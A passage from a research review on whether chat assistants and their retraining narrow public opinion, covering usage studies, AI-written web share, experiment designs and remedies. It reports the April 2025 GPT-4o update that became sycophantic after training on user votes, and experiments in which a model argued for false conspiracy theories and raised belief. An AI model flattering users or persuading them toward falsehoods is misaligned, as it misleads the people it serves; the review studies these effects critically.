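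The users and their tasks also changed. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later and larger release of WildChat with 812,650 conversations from 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. In WildChat, requests to generate text rose from 22.8 to 55.3 percent of conversations over the study period, while simple factual questions fell from 32.2 to 16.6 percent. A shift of that size would change the mix of concepts even if nobody's views changed. Among Copilot users, changes in the whole population were about three times as large as changes within individuals, and came mostly from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. A trend across all of WildChat may therefore be poor evidence of whether individual users changed. The per-user estimates matter more, but they are the weakest part of the evidence. They also depend on treating each scrambled internet address as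 one person, which Hicke and Tomlinson consider unreliable.

A new model can also change what people type without having learned anything from them. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examined the opening messages of 139,535 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users. People settled into habits of phrasing within a handful of sessions, then began experimenting again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The study covers how people phrase their messages rather than their opinions, and it makes no causal claim. Still, it gives a reason to expect messages to change when people switch models, whatever the new model's training data contained. If a new version of GPT-4 gave narrower answers because of ordinary post-training, as the Olmo models did, users' follow-up questions might narrow too. That would be evidence that models influence people, but not that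 people's earlier messages had influenced the model.

This study assumes that people influence the model. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI may not have trained on these particular conversations, but argue that this doesn't matter as long as WildChat resembles GPT use in general. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat doesn't resemble ordinary use of Copilot, because it contains too many expert users and too much traffic from programs. They didn't compare it with ChatGPT, but WildChat's users came through a free page on a site for machine learning developers, so they were probably not typical of ChatGPT's users either.

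When the horizontal axis is time, the kink design can mistake a smooth trend for an effect of a model switch. Suppose diversity rises in spring, levels off in June and falls in summer, in one smooth curve with no event behind it. Straight lines fitted on either side of a June switch would meet at a sharp bend. More flexible curves reduce this problem but make the slope at the edge of the data harder to estimate. The per-user regression has a similar problem, because the number of switches so far is the same for everyone on a given date and increases only a few times. Any bend in the general trend, such as one at the end of the school year, could be mistaken for an effect of new versions.

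Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence, which is fair. On their main measure, diversity bent downward near three separate dates, which is more than noise alone would usually produce. I would put more weight on the June 2023 result than on the other two, but none of the three shows that retraining caused the change. Later papers are also cautious. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites the study as partial support, since diversity rose in some periods, and *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) says that the closed loop, in which people's more uniform output becomes training data for the models that made it uniform, remains unstudied. Developers could test this far better by giving randomly chosen users different versions of a model, a design the next section discusses.

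### The GPT-4o rollback

Developers' own documents are better evidence that models are trained on users' reactions. The best-documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company saw that the model was behaving badly, and it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The first public explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

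According to the longer account, OpenAI's usual automated evaluations generally looked good before the release, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

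Users' approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release. It could still influence releases even if a developer never trained on votes. A company that builds several candidate models and releases the one users prefer is selecting among whole models, much as users select among single answers. The people who judge the next candidate have also spent months using the previous one.

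The effect of users' votes depends on the other reward signals used in training. OpenAI says that it combines many, including correctness, safety and agreement with its published guidelines. It suspects that other changes, including fresher data and better use of the assistant's memory of past chats, also contributed to the failure. The company's account doesn't give the weights of the signals, so outsiders can't tell how strongly votes affect a typical update.

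Neither account shows that earlier versions had changed how users vote. The flawed model was available for about four days, too short for its effects to influence another round of training. Flattery also does not obviously narrow opinions, as noted in the first section.

As one of its planned remedies, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should discourage flattery that pleases people today and annoys them next month. But this could also affect the feedback loop, because long-term satisfaction is easiest to measure in people who keep using the product, and they have had the most exposure to it. People who left because they disliked its answers would count for less unless the company sought their feedback.

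OpenAI's training summary and Anthropic's opt-out policy, both described in the first section, don't show whether the conversations used in training contained opinions or were mostly requests to fix code.

### How much public text models wrote

Models' output returns to training through the public web, and outsiders can estimate how much. Their estimates of the AI-written share of the web range from 10 percent to about half, mainly because they cover different pages.

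Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24 percent of crawlable pages has a 95 percent interval of 22.9 to 24.4 percent, which allows for uncertainty about how often the detectors err. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year in the two years before January 2025 and has grown nearly twice as fast since. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, found signs of AI authorship on only 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026.

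Both teams used pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, and the same open detector. The difference in language makes the gap harder to explain, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. They corrected for AI text that detectors miss, weighted their sample to match the whole archive and excluded pages with under 500 characters of text, whereas Pew counted the pages its detector flagged. The correction for missed text probably explains much of the gap, and the true share is probably closer to 24 percent than to 10.

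The share is higher among recent pages. Bestvater and colleagues found AI text on 35 percent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, according to Pew Research Center's notes on method. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) used the Internet Archive to estimate the share at about 35 percent of newly published websites by mid-2025. Graphite, a marketing firm, sampled 55,400 English articles and lists. It found that the AI-written share of new articles reached 48 percent within two years of ChatGPT's release and has stayed at around half since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

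| Estimate | Pages counted | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, old and new | July 2026 | 10 percent |
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, old and new, corrected for errors | August 2026 | 24 percent |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35 percent |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly published | Mid-2025 | about 35 percent |
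| Graphite | English, new articles and lists | Early 2025 to early 2026 | about half |

The share of all pages can keep rising while the share of new articles stays level, because new pages replace old ones and the web as a whole moves toward the mixture in new writing. If that mixture stayed near half, the overall share would rise for years and then level off near or below half.

If a developer trained on an unfiltered random sample of the 2026 web, the synthetic share of the training data, λ, would be about 0.24. In the earlier example of an 80–20 public and a model that raises the odds to the power 1.1, the majority's share of the training data would then settle at 81 percent, compared with 82 percent at λ = 0.5. By this estimate, the web alone would not narrow opinion severely, provided that the people who write the rest of it keep their own opinions. Many different models wrote the AI-generated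 pages, so any one model's share is smaller still, although a lean that the models have in common would add up.

The average is also misleading because the AI text is concentrated on pages where few people argue. Visokay and colleagues attribute 79 percent of the growth since the end of 2021 to the least connected sites, including those of a dog-walking service, a hair salon and a pizza restaurant. They cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, which detected AI use in about 9 percent, mostly in small local outlets. Newspaper articles are more like the letters about road charges than a restaurant's home page is, so a crawl that included both would give a poor estimate of λ for public debate. The share of AI text in opinion pieces, forum posts and comments would be more informative than any of the figures in the table.

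### Has the range of expressed opinion changed?

The closest thing to population data comes from Dolezal and colleagues, who sampled new websites each month from August 2022 to May 2025. They converted the longest paragraph of each page into a vector and measured how similar each month's paragraphs were to one another. Paragraphs were more similar in months with more AI text (correlation 0.47). The average similarity between two AI-written pages was 0.070, about a third higher than the 0.053 between two human-written pages.

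Pairs of AI-written pages are about a third more similar than pairs of human-written pages, but both scores are low on a scale where identical texts score 1. If about 35 percent of new pages are AI-written, only about 12 percent of random pairs consist of two AI pages. If a mixed pair is as similar as two human pages, which is a guess, the average similarity of all new pages would rise by about 4 percent. If AI pages formed a cluster unlike human writing, mixed pairs would be less similar and the average could fall.

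The data from Dolezal and colleagues are not enough to show that the range of acceptable views online is narrowing, as they suggest it may be. Two paragraphs can be similar because both sell roofing, and if businesses use AI to write sales pages, AI text will look uniform for reasons unrelated to opinion. This could also explain why AI pages scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. The monthly correlation is also weak evidence, because the AI share rose through most of the period and would correlate with anything else that was rising. They found no significant link between AI text and similarity of style.

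In the same study, 61 percent of American adults leaned toward agreeing that the range of unique ideas and diverse viewpoints shrinks as AI text spreads. People who seldom used AI were more likely to believe in its harms than regular users. These are opinions about narrowing, which are a poor substitute for measuring it. Majorities also believed that AI text was making the web less accurate and its style more uniform, but the tests of web pages found no significant evidence for either.

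Wording has changed more visibly. Bestvater and colleagues counted phrases typical of AI on pages published since ChatGPT's release. A set of words including "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal" rose from 12 uses per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026. But the count includes pages that models wrote, so it doesn't show how many people have adopted the words.

Surveys that have asked the public the same questions for decades would be a better source. Anyone could use the published answers to calculate the effective number of opinions on each question before and after 2022, but the results would be hard to explain. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to Bestvater and colleagues. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the opinions of people who wrote with a one-sided assistant moved by 10 percentage points. If all chatbot users moved that far, the national figure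 would move by 5 points. An election campaign or a change in petrol prices can have as large an effect, and the range of answers to a question about road charges could narrow simply because the charge had worked. Comparing heavy users with people who never use chatbots would help only a little, because the two groups differed in age, education and politics before chatbots were available.

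## How to detect a narrowing and trace its cause

To show that a model narrowed people's opinions, a study has to randomly assign people to models and begin before the narrowing does. Nobody seems to have run such a study through several rounds of retraining, but researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

### A monitoring design

The design starts with a list of contested questions whose wording stays the same for years, because small changes of wording can have larger effects than the effect under study. In *The One-Word Census*, models answered "diamond" 30 percent of the time when asked to name a gemstone and 88 percent of the time when asked for a precious stone. Questions also go out of date. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, but left out immigration because the relevant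 facts had since changed. Researchers who replace a question should ask both the old and new versions in one survey round, so that the switch doesn't look like a change in opinion.

People should give their views on a topic before they see what a model says about it. Hewitt and colleagues recorded 4,088 Americans' views on one topic each, had them chat with one of six assistants, and asked again. Jakesch and colleagues skipped the first survey because people who have just stated a view tend to stick to it. Surveying only a randomly chosen half in advance addresses this problem, because any difference between the two halves' final answers shows how much the early survey affected them.

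An *unexposed holdout* is a group of people, or a dataset, that researchers keep free of the model's influence for comparison. A group with no assistant would show the total effect of using one, but few people will give up a tool they like for a year. Keeping some users on an old version is easier, but shows only the effect of the updates. Neither group is fully unexposed, because its members still read web pages and letters that other people wrote with a model. If this indirect exposure moves the holdout a quarter as far as direct use moves everyone else, the comparison captures only three quarters of the effect. Assigning whole towns instead of individuals reduces this leakage, but also reduces the effective sample size.

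The survey then has to be repeated for each model version. Qiu and colleagues had to infer the effect of new versions from bends in a trend, which other events could also have caused. A developer can avoid this problem by giving each new version to randomly chosen users some weeks before the rest, so that both groups live through the same events while using different versions.

Finally, researchers should record the model's answers separately from people's. They should put the same questions to the model many times, with the settings its users get, because settings can change the answers. *The One-Word Census* tested 25 models whose step-by-step reasoning can be switched off, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with their default settings than with reasoning off. It also shows how to check that the instrument is stable, by comparing the change in answers over time with the difference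 between two random halves of the same data. Between July and the autumn of 2026, the answers of 41 models changed by no more than that difference.

If the model's range narrows first and the exposed group's range follows while the holdout's doesn't, the model is the likely cause. If both groups narrow together, the cause is probably something else. To test whether people's feedback narrows the model in turn, the developer can fine-tune two copies of the same model, one on the exposed group's messages and ratings and one on the holdout's, and compare their answers to the questions.

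### Four causes of the same fall

Suppose a developer's chat logs show that opposition to traffic measures has fallen from 40 to 30 percent of the opinions users express. There were 1,000 users to begin with, 400 of them opposed. Any of these histories would produce the fall:

- 143 opponents closed their accounts, which leaves 257 opponents among 857 users.
- Users oppose road charges 60 percent of the time and bus lanes 20 percent of the time, and the conversation moved from an even mixture of the two subjects to one quarter road charges and three quarters bus lanes.
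- 143 opponents kept using the assistant but stopped mentioning their view.
- 100 opponents changed their minds.

Each feature of the design rules out one of these causes. Each column in the table adds a control to those in the column on its left. If the narrowing disappears when a control is added, the cause is the one that control rules out.

| Cause | All users, any topic | All users, fixed questions | Same people, fixed questions, in public | Same people, fixed questions, in private |
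|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different topics | falls | steady | steady | steady |
| Different people answering | falls | falls | steady | steady |
| People falling silent | falls | falls | falls | steady |
| People changing their minds | falls | falls | falls | falls |

Several causes will usually operate at once, and the difference between neighbouring columns then gives a rough size for each.

Entropy makes it easy to separate a change in topics from a change in views. The effective number for a whole archive equals the effective number of topics multiplied by a typical effective number of views within each topic. An archive with four equally common topics, each with two equally common views, has an effective number of 8. If everyone starts writing about only one of those topics, the number falls to 2, although no view has lost support.

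Tracking the same people over time only works if researchers also follow those who leave. People who quit an assistant because they dislike its answers are likely to stop answering its surveys too, so researchers have to contact them some other way, and probably pay them. The account closures are also a finding, since those people no longer supply training data.

Silence is harder to measure because every answer is an expressed opinion. The practical approach is to compare what people say when more and less is at stake, such as in a signed comment and an anonymous questionnaire. The two can give very different results. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Both kinds of conversation changed what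 people believed. Arguing against the theory also had a large effect on the mock social media posts they wrote, but arguing for it had little, so someone who monitored only the posts would have missed the rise in belief.

A *list experiment* gives respondents more privacy. Half the sample reports how many of four harmless statements they agree with, and the other half does the same with a sensitive statement added to the list. The difference between the average counts estimates the share of people who hold the sensitive view, without anyone having to admit to it. The counts are noisy, so the method can detect many people hiding a view but not a change of a percentage point or two.

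### Learning or influence

If a good assistant explains what happened to traffic in cities that introduced road charges, people's forecasts should become more alike, and few would want to prevent that. But the size of a change in opinion doesn't show whether people learned something. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The sizes of these changes were not significantly different, although fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the theories false. People's own impressions don't show whether they learned something either, since participants gave the model that argued for the theory higher marks for argument quality and new information.

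One informative comparison is to require the model to use only accurate claims. When Costello and colleagues did this with a standard version of GPT-4o, the amount it raised people's belief in a theory fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, while the amount it lowered belief stayed at about 11 points. Any change in opinion that remains under this rule is more likely to come from learning. This isn't proof, because mostly accurate claims still raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. An assistant could also narrow opinion on road charges by choosing true facts from one side, so researchers need to check which arguments it leaves out.

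Another test is to compare people who talk with a model to people who only read the evidence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes an experiment run about a week after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Half the participants discussed conspiracy theories about the attempt with a model, a quarter read static information, and a quarter debated with a model whether cats or dogs make better companions. If the static information changes beliefs as much as the conversation does, the evidence probably accounts for the change. If only the conversation changes beliefs, its persuasiveness or its fit to the individual may also matter, or it may explain the evidence better.

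The third check is whether people revise their views when the evidence changes. Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending below its starting level. Views that people can correct this easily are not locked in. But the correction came only minutes after the misleading conversation, and a view that someone has held and defended for a year may be much harder to shift.

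Hewitt and colleagues propose a different standard, the *deliberative poll*. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. On this view, a model's influence is less worrying if it moves people in the same direction as such a poll. Across the 65 proposals, the average shifts after a chat correlated with the shifts in the earlier polls. The shifts in a control group that chatted about travel did not, so discussing the topic accounts for the match.

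The spread of opinion, measured as the standard deviation of answers on a scale from 0 to 10, fell by 0.13 in the deliberative polls and rose by about 0.1 after the chats. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 in the polls and hardly changed after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the assistants may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this.

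This is some of the most direct evidence on whether current assistants narrow opinion, and they did not do so after one conversation. It is weaker evidence that they widen opinion, because the spread did not rise significantly more than in the control group (p = 0.07). The comparison also shows that a fall in spread isn't bad in itself, since a process designed to be fair and informative produced one.

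Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge limits to using the polls as a benchmark. Experts choose the briefing material, all the data come from the United States, and a model might sometimes inform people better than the poll did. Training a model to match the polls would also push users toward one set of outcomes.

Some questions allow a simpler check. Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among right ones, and researchers could do the same with people's arguments by fact-checking the claims, dropping the false ones, and measuring the variety that remains. Learning should mostly remove mistaken claims. If people also stop making sound arguments, or stop disagreeing about how to weigh clean air against the cost to poorer commuters, better evidence probably isn't the whole explanation.

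### Estimating the strength of feedback

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* shows how to recover the feedback strength *b* from three successive models, without waiting for them to converge. Suppose the score is the share of people that the model predicts will favour road charges, and three versions give 0.50, 0.58 and 0.628. Each score is a fixed independent part plus *b* times the previous score. Subtracting one equation from the next removes the independent part, so each change is *b* times the change before it:

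$$b=\frac{0.628-0.58}{0.58-0.50}=\frac{0.048}{0.08}=0.6$$

The independent part is 0.58 − 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.28, and the scores will settle at 0.28/(1 − 0.6) = 0.70. If the developer penalises large scores with strength δ, *b* is the ratio multiplied by 1 + δ.

The method depends on the assumption that only the model's score changes between rounds. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the feedback in the two rounds, $u_1$ and $u_2$ the independent parts, and $m_0$, $m_1$, $m_2$ the scores. Then

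$$m_2-m_1=b_2(m_1-m_0)+(b_2-b_1)\,m_0+(u_2-u_1)$$

and the ratio gives *b* only if the last two terms are zero. Suppose people come to trust the assistant slightly more, so that *b* rises from 0.60 to 0.65. The third score is then 0.657 instead of 0.628, and the ratio is 0.96. The calculated resting point is 2.6, on a scale that ends at 1, while the true one is 0.80.

Changes in public opinion can mislead in the same way. If the model has no influence and the news moves support for road charges from 50 to 58 to 62.8 percent, a model that tracks support perfectly will produce the original three scores. The formula will still return 0.6. A fourth version offers a partial check, because its score should be 0.657 if *b* and the independent part are constant. But if support happened to level off at the same rate, the fourth score would match anyway.

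Sampling error also matters, because the formula divides one small difference by another. Estimating each score from about 2,400 sampled answers gives a standard error of 0.01, and the 95 percent interval for *b* then runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.1. With 240,000 answers per version, which is feasible for a developer, the interval narrows to about 0.55 to 0.65. More sampling doesn't help if the training method changes between versions. DeepSeek built v3-0324 and v3.2 on the same pretrained base, yet in *The One-Word Census* v3.2's typical answer was only about a third as likely as v3-0324's to match other models' answers.

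A better method adds random variation on purpose. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, add a small random amount to each prediction before deployment and then check whether the next round's predictions moved with it. Trends and news can't be correlated with noise that a computer drew at random, so any relationship must come from feedback. In the simplest case, the estimate and its approximate standard error are

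$$\hat b=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{next prediction},\ \text{noise})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat b)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{\text{SD of next prediction}}{\text{SD of noise}}$$

where *n* is the number of items. With noise half as large as the natural variation, 400 items give a standard error of 0.1, and 100,000 give 0.006. Wager and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that was part of a search engine. They added artificial feedback to its historical logs, following rules that broke their own assumptions, and the method still recovered the approximate shape of the effect. The test shows that the method can find feedback of a known kind, but not how much the live system had.

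For opinions, the developer would randomly slant the assistant's answers slightly toward one side on some questions and toward the other on others, then check whether the next model leans the same way. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) notes that adding more noise makes it possible to measure feedback better but makes the published predictions worse. Here the worse predictions would be deliberately slanted answers on contested questions, so the slants would have to be small and users would have to agree to them.

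Wager and colleagues point out that the method also can't identify an effect that is the same for every item, because it detects only influence that varies with what the model predicts. If using an assistant made people more moderate on every question, whatever it told them, only a holdout would reveal the change.

### How many people it takes

Small minorities need large samples. Suppose 5 percent of people hold a view and the researchers want to detect a fall to 4 percent. They accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of seeing a real fall. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so the number needed in each group is

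$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.05\times0.95+0.04\times0.96)}{(0.05-0.04)^2}\approx 6{,}700$$

Changes to the design raise or lower this number considerably.

| Design | People per group |
|---|---|
| One question, fall from 5 to 4 percent | 6,700 |
| One question, fall from 5 to 4.5 percent | 28,000 |
| 50 questions, with a strict correction for testing so many | 15,000 |
| Whole towns assigned, 100 people surveyed in each, neighbours slightly alike (correlation 0.02) | 20,000 |
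| Same people surveyed before and after | 2,300 |

The last row assumes that 1.5 percent of the exposed group drop the view and 0.5 percent take it up, while 0.5 percent of the holdout move each way. It shows why recording answers in advance is worthwhile, but people who answer carelessly switch back and forth, which would raise the number.

Studies large enough to measure average shifts in opinion can be far too small to detect a narrowing. Hewitt and colleagues had about 340 people per topic, of whom roughly 255 discussed it with a model. Only about 13 of those 255 would hold a view shared by 5 percent of the public.

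### What each measure misses

The effective number of opinions barely responds to the loss of a rare view. It also comes out too low in small samples, which miss rare views by chance. With 20 views and 100 respondents, it is around 9 percent too low, so comparing a small holdout with a large exposed group would make the holdout look narrower even if both had the same mix of opinions.

Coverage of minority views is the number of views on a fixed list that still have a minimum level of support. It detects losses of minority views that entropy misses, but it can stay perfect while the majority grows from 50 to 80 percent. The fixed list also omits views that people develop after the study begins, such as a new compromise. Researchers can reduce this problem by having people label the views in a sample of free-text answers at each round.

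Text similarity is the easiest measure to use because software can compute it for millions of documents. A score of 1 means two texts are identical, but it is hard to know what score to expect from people who disagree. An earlier paper on what it called the "Artificial Hivemind" treated a similarity of 0.8 as a sign of convergence, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to different prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that this baseline is too low, because any two sensible answers to the same prompt will score higher. For example, if the prompt asks for a metaphor about time, one answer might describe a river and another a thief who steals hours. Pairs like this, which answer the same prompt with different ideas, score about 0.70 to 0.72.

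Letters for and against road charges share most of their vocabulary, so texts can look alike even when their writers disagree. Karouzos and colleagues measured both similarity and contradiction. On the PRISM prompts, the Think model's answers had lost most of their variety in meaning, but a classifier still judged that they contradicted one another more often than they agreed. The researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected a range of positions or an incoherent model. A measure of contradiction tracks differences of opinion more closely than a measure of similarity, if researchers check it against human judgment.

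Agreement across models shows whether people who switch assistants meet different views. *The One-Word Census* gave 105 models each of 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times and counted exact matches, which avoids the problem of similarity scores. In the 14 categories with comparable human data, the most common answer took 75 percent of the models' votes, with one vote per model, and 34 percent of the people's. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The people were American undergraduates in about 2004, and a broader public would probably have varied more.

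However, choosing a tree isn't taking a position, and the census doesn't cover reasoning, tone or longer conversations. It also gives a little-used model the same weight as a popular one. Hewitt and colleagues measured opinions more directly. They compared how six assistants, each from a different developer, shifted people's views, and found no significant differences on any topic after correcting for the number of tests. If rival assistants push people the same way, a holdout group that uses a competitor's product is still exposed.

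Measures of model output, including agreement across models, can show what people are offered but not whether public opinion has narrowed. The six measures that Qiu and colleagues applied to users' messages often gave conflicting results, so researchers should choose their main measure before they see the data and report the share of each minority view next to any single summary number.

### Who could run it

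Only developers know which users saw which answers, on which dates and from which version. They also know which conversations entered training and can assign versions at random. Qiu and colleagues call for randomized trials in their list of limitations and say that AI laboratories are well placed to run them. But developers have a reason not to look, or not to publish, because evidence that their product narrows political opinion would embarrass them, and outsiders would find it hard to believe a finding that it doesn't.

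Researchers outside the company can do part of the work. Hewitt and colleagues studied one round of exposure, with conversations of about ten minutes, using only a recruitment platform and access to the public models. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers on the user's screen, which would let researchers randomize what volunteers see for months without the company's help.

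Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe online experiments on search engines in which consistently moving results down the page distorted the traffic to the first position by as much as 66 percent. Existing records can sometimes provide a lower bound on how far a company could steer its users, without a new experiment. *Performative Power* (2022) takes such a bound from an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first raised clicks by 0.0048 per view, or 21 percent.

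None of these methods can trace the influence into the next model, because outsiders don't control what the developer trains on. Outsiders could simulate that step by fine-tuning open models on data from their own volunteers, but the result would apply only to those models.

A joint arrangement would cover the whole feedback loop. A survey organisation would hold people's answers, the developer would hold the record of their exposure to the model, and a third party would link the two through coded identifiers and publish the result whatever it showed. This would also keep a file of users' political opinions out of the developer's hands. People tell a pollster things they might not tell a company that trains models on their conversations, so this would probably also improve the data on opinions people keep to themselves.

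## What could interrupt the narrowing

A remedy can change the training data, how answers are chosen for that data, how the developer collects people's views, or what the assistant shows its readers. The table lists remedies in that order, along with what researchers have tested each one on. None of these tests followed real people's opinions through repeated retraining.

| Remedy | Where it acts | Tests so far |
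|---|---|---|
| Human text from outside the loop | Training data | Language models of up to 8 billion parameters, three rounds |
| Designed reference data | Training data | Small image model, 20 rounds, simulated users |
| Balancing groups' choices | Selection | Small image model and GPT-2, simulated users |
| Reward-based reweighting | Selection | Language model of 1.5 billion parameters, simulated users |
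| Rewards calibrated to disagreement | Selection | Model of 8 billion parameters, no repeated retraining |
| Asking for people's views first | Collection | None in a retraining loop |
| Several positions in one answer | Deployment | Smaller language models, no repeated retraining |
| A model for each user | Deployment | Equations and simulations of writing style |

### Text from outside the loop

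Training on a constant share of text that the model did not influence removes the model's starting slant over time and keeps the views in that text from disappearing. Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this on political text. In the news loop described earlier, the rightward movement was about three quarters smaller when the models trained on real articles instead of their predecessors' text. Those articles predate chat assistants, so this in effect tested training on an old archive.

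Wang and colleagues also tried a method that needed no new real articles. They kept the original 5,000 and added each round's synthetic text to them. On the news task this slowed the rightward movement but never reversed it, and it did not help at all in runs with Llama 2 7B where each model started from the previous one. One likely reason is that the real articles were diluted, making up only a quarter of the pool by the third round. On a second task, which measured a growing preference for factual answers over creative ones, the method did almost as well as training on real data.

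Text that the model hasn't influenced is hard to get. People who don't use chatbots differ from those who do, so a developer who collected text or ratings only from them would get a skewed sample. Paying people to write without an assistant prevents copying, but what they have already read can still influence what they write.

A dated archive avoids exposure altogether, but it can freeze old opinion. Suppose that 40 percent of the letters in an archive favour road charges, and that support has since risen to 60 percent because a trial went well. The developer trains on 50 percent model output, 30 percent archive and 20 percent fresh text. The model settles at

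$$\frac{0.3\times40+0.2\times60}{0.3+0.2}=48\text{ percent}$$

The share of synthetic data affects how quickly the model settles, but not where. If readers' opinions then move toward the model's, training on the archive offsets part of a real change in opinion. A developer could reduce this problem by taking the arguments from the archive and the proportions of each view from a current survey of people with little exposure to the model. This would still leave out arguments first made after the archive ends.

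### Designing the reference data

The developer can also choose which reference data to collect. Wei and colleagues set a minimum share for each kind of output they want to protect and look for the cheapest data that guarantee those shares. Their procedure uses a worst case because no formula gives the point where the model and its users finally settle for each choice of data.

1. List the kinds of output, such as views on road charges. Choose the features to protect and a minimum θ for each.
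2. Estimate what one sample of each kind costs. Rare views cost more to find and check.
3. Fix a synthetic share λ, and assume the worst about the synthetic part, which is that users pick only answers with the least possible amount of the protected feature.
4. Find the cheapest reference data that meet every minimum even then.
5. Repeat for other values of λ and keep the cheapest result.

Let $g_i$ be the share of the reference data that belongs to kind *i*, $a_i$ the amount of the protected feature in that kind, and $a_{\min}$ the smallest such amount. The model's output then contains at least $(1-\lambda)\sum_i g_i a_i+\lambda a_{\min}$ of the feature, so the condition for step 4 is

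$$\sum_i g_i\,a_i\ \ge\ \frac{\theta-\lambda\,a_{\min}}{1-\lambda}$$

If the features are the views themselves, $a_i$ is 1 for the protected view and 0 for the others, and the protected view's share of the reference data must be at least θ/(1 − λ). For example, to keep a view at 7 percent of the output when half of the data are synthetic, the developer must make it 14 percent of the reference data. The cost and the conditions are both weighted sums of the shares $g_i$, so step 4 is a *linear program*, a standard problem that software solves quickly.

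Wei and colleagues state this condition only for the very small shares of synthetic data at which they can prove there is a single resting point. The minimum depends only on the model fitting its training mixture, not on that proof, so the method also works at larger shares.

They tested it on their ten classes of small photographs, with simulated users who at first preferred aeroplanes. The goal was to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at no less than 8 percent of the output. They set the cost of those images at 25 to 30 units each, compared with 1 unit for aeroplanes and cars. The table gives the results after 20 rounds, from one run per setting.

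| Reference data | Synthetic share (percent) | Cost per round | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten classes equally | 50 | 41,000 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| All ten classes equally | 20 | 65,600 | 11.2 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 10.5 |
| Designed | 67 | 44,043 | 8.4 | 11.3 | 8.8 | 9.2 |

The designed data met all four minimums and cost a third less than the equal mixture that also met them, but it protected only the classes with minimums. The published costs match a training set with 400 images of each protected class, 43 images of aeroplanes or cars, and no birds, cats, deer or dogs. Solving the paper's equations for this design gives a resting point where about two thirds of the output is aeroplanes, each protected class has about 8.5 percent, and the four classes without reference data have disappeared. The effective number of classes is about 3, compared with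 6 for the equal mixture at a synthetic share of 50 percent. The design can therefore meet every target and still narrow the output more than a cheaper mixture that misses them.

The search favours this kind of result. Keeping a class at 8 percent of 5,000 images takes 400 reference images whatever the synthetic share, λ. Raising λ only removes the cheap reference images that fill the rest, so the cost is lowest at the highest λ that still leaves room for the protected classes. Setting a minimum for every view fixes this but removes most of the saving. For each view to keep at least half of its original share of public opinion, λ can be at most 50 percent, and at that level the reference data must match the public exactly.

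### Choosing what enters training

The developer can keep the same data sources and change which answers it selects from them. Falahati and colleagues note that the weights of the two groups in their model can be a policy choice instead of a measure of the groups' sizes. In the earlier example, 60 percent of users preferred road charges, each user chose between two answers, and the minority view disappeared. If the developer counts the two groups' picks equally, each view wins half of the mixed pairs, and the model's split stays where it started. But if one view's share falls by chance, nothing restores it. With three or more answers to choose from, equal weighting pulls the model toward 50–50.

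Weighting groups equally pushes the model toward a 50–50 split even when the public is split 60–40. The developer also has to know which group each user belongs to, which for political views means keeping sensitive records. Someone also has to decide what counts as a group, because equal weighting would give a group of a few hundred people as much influence as one containing half the country.

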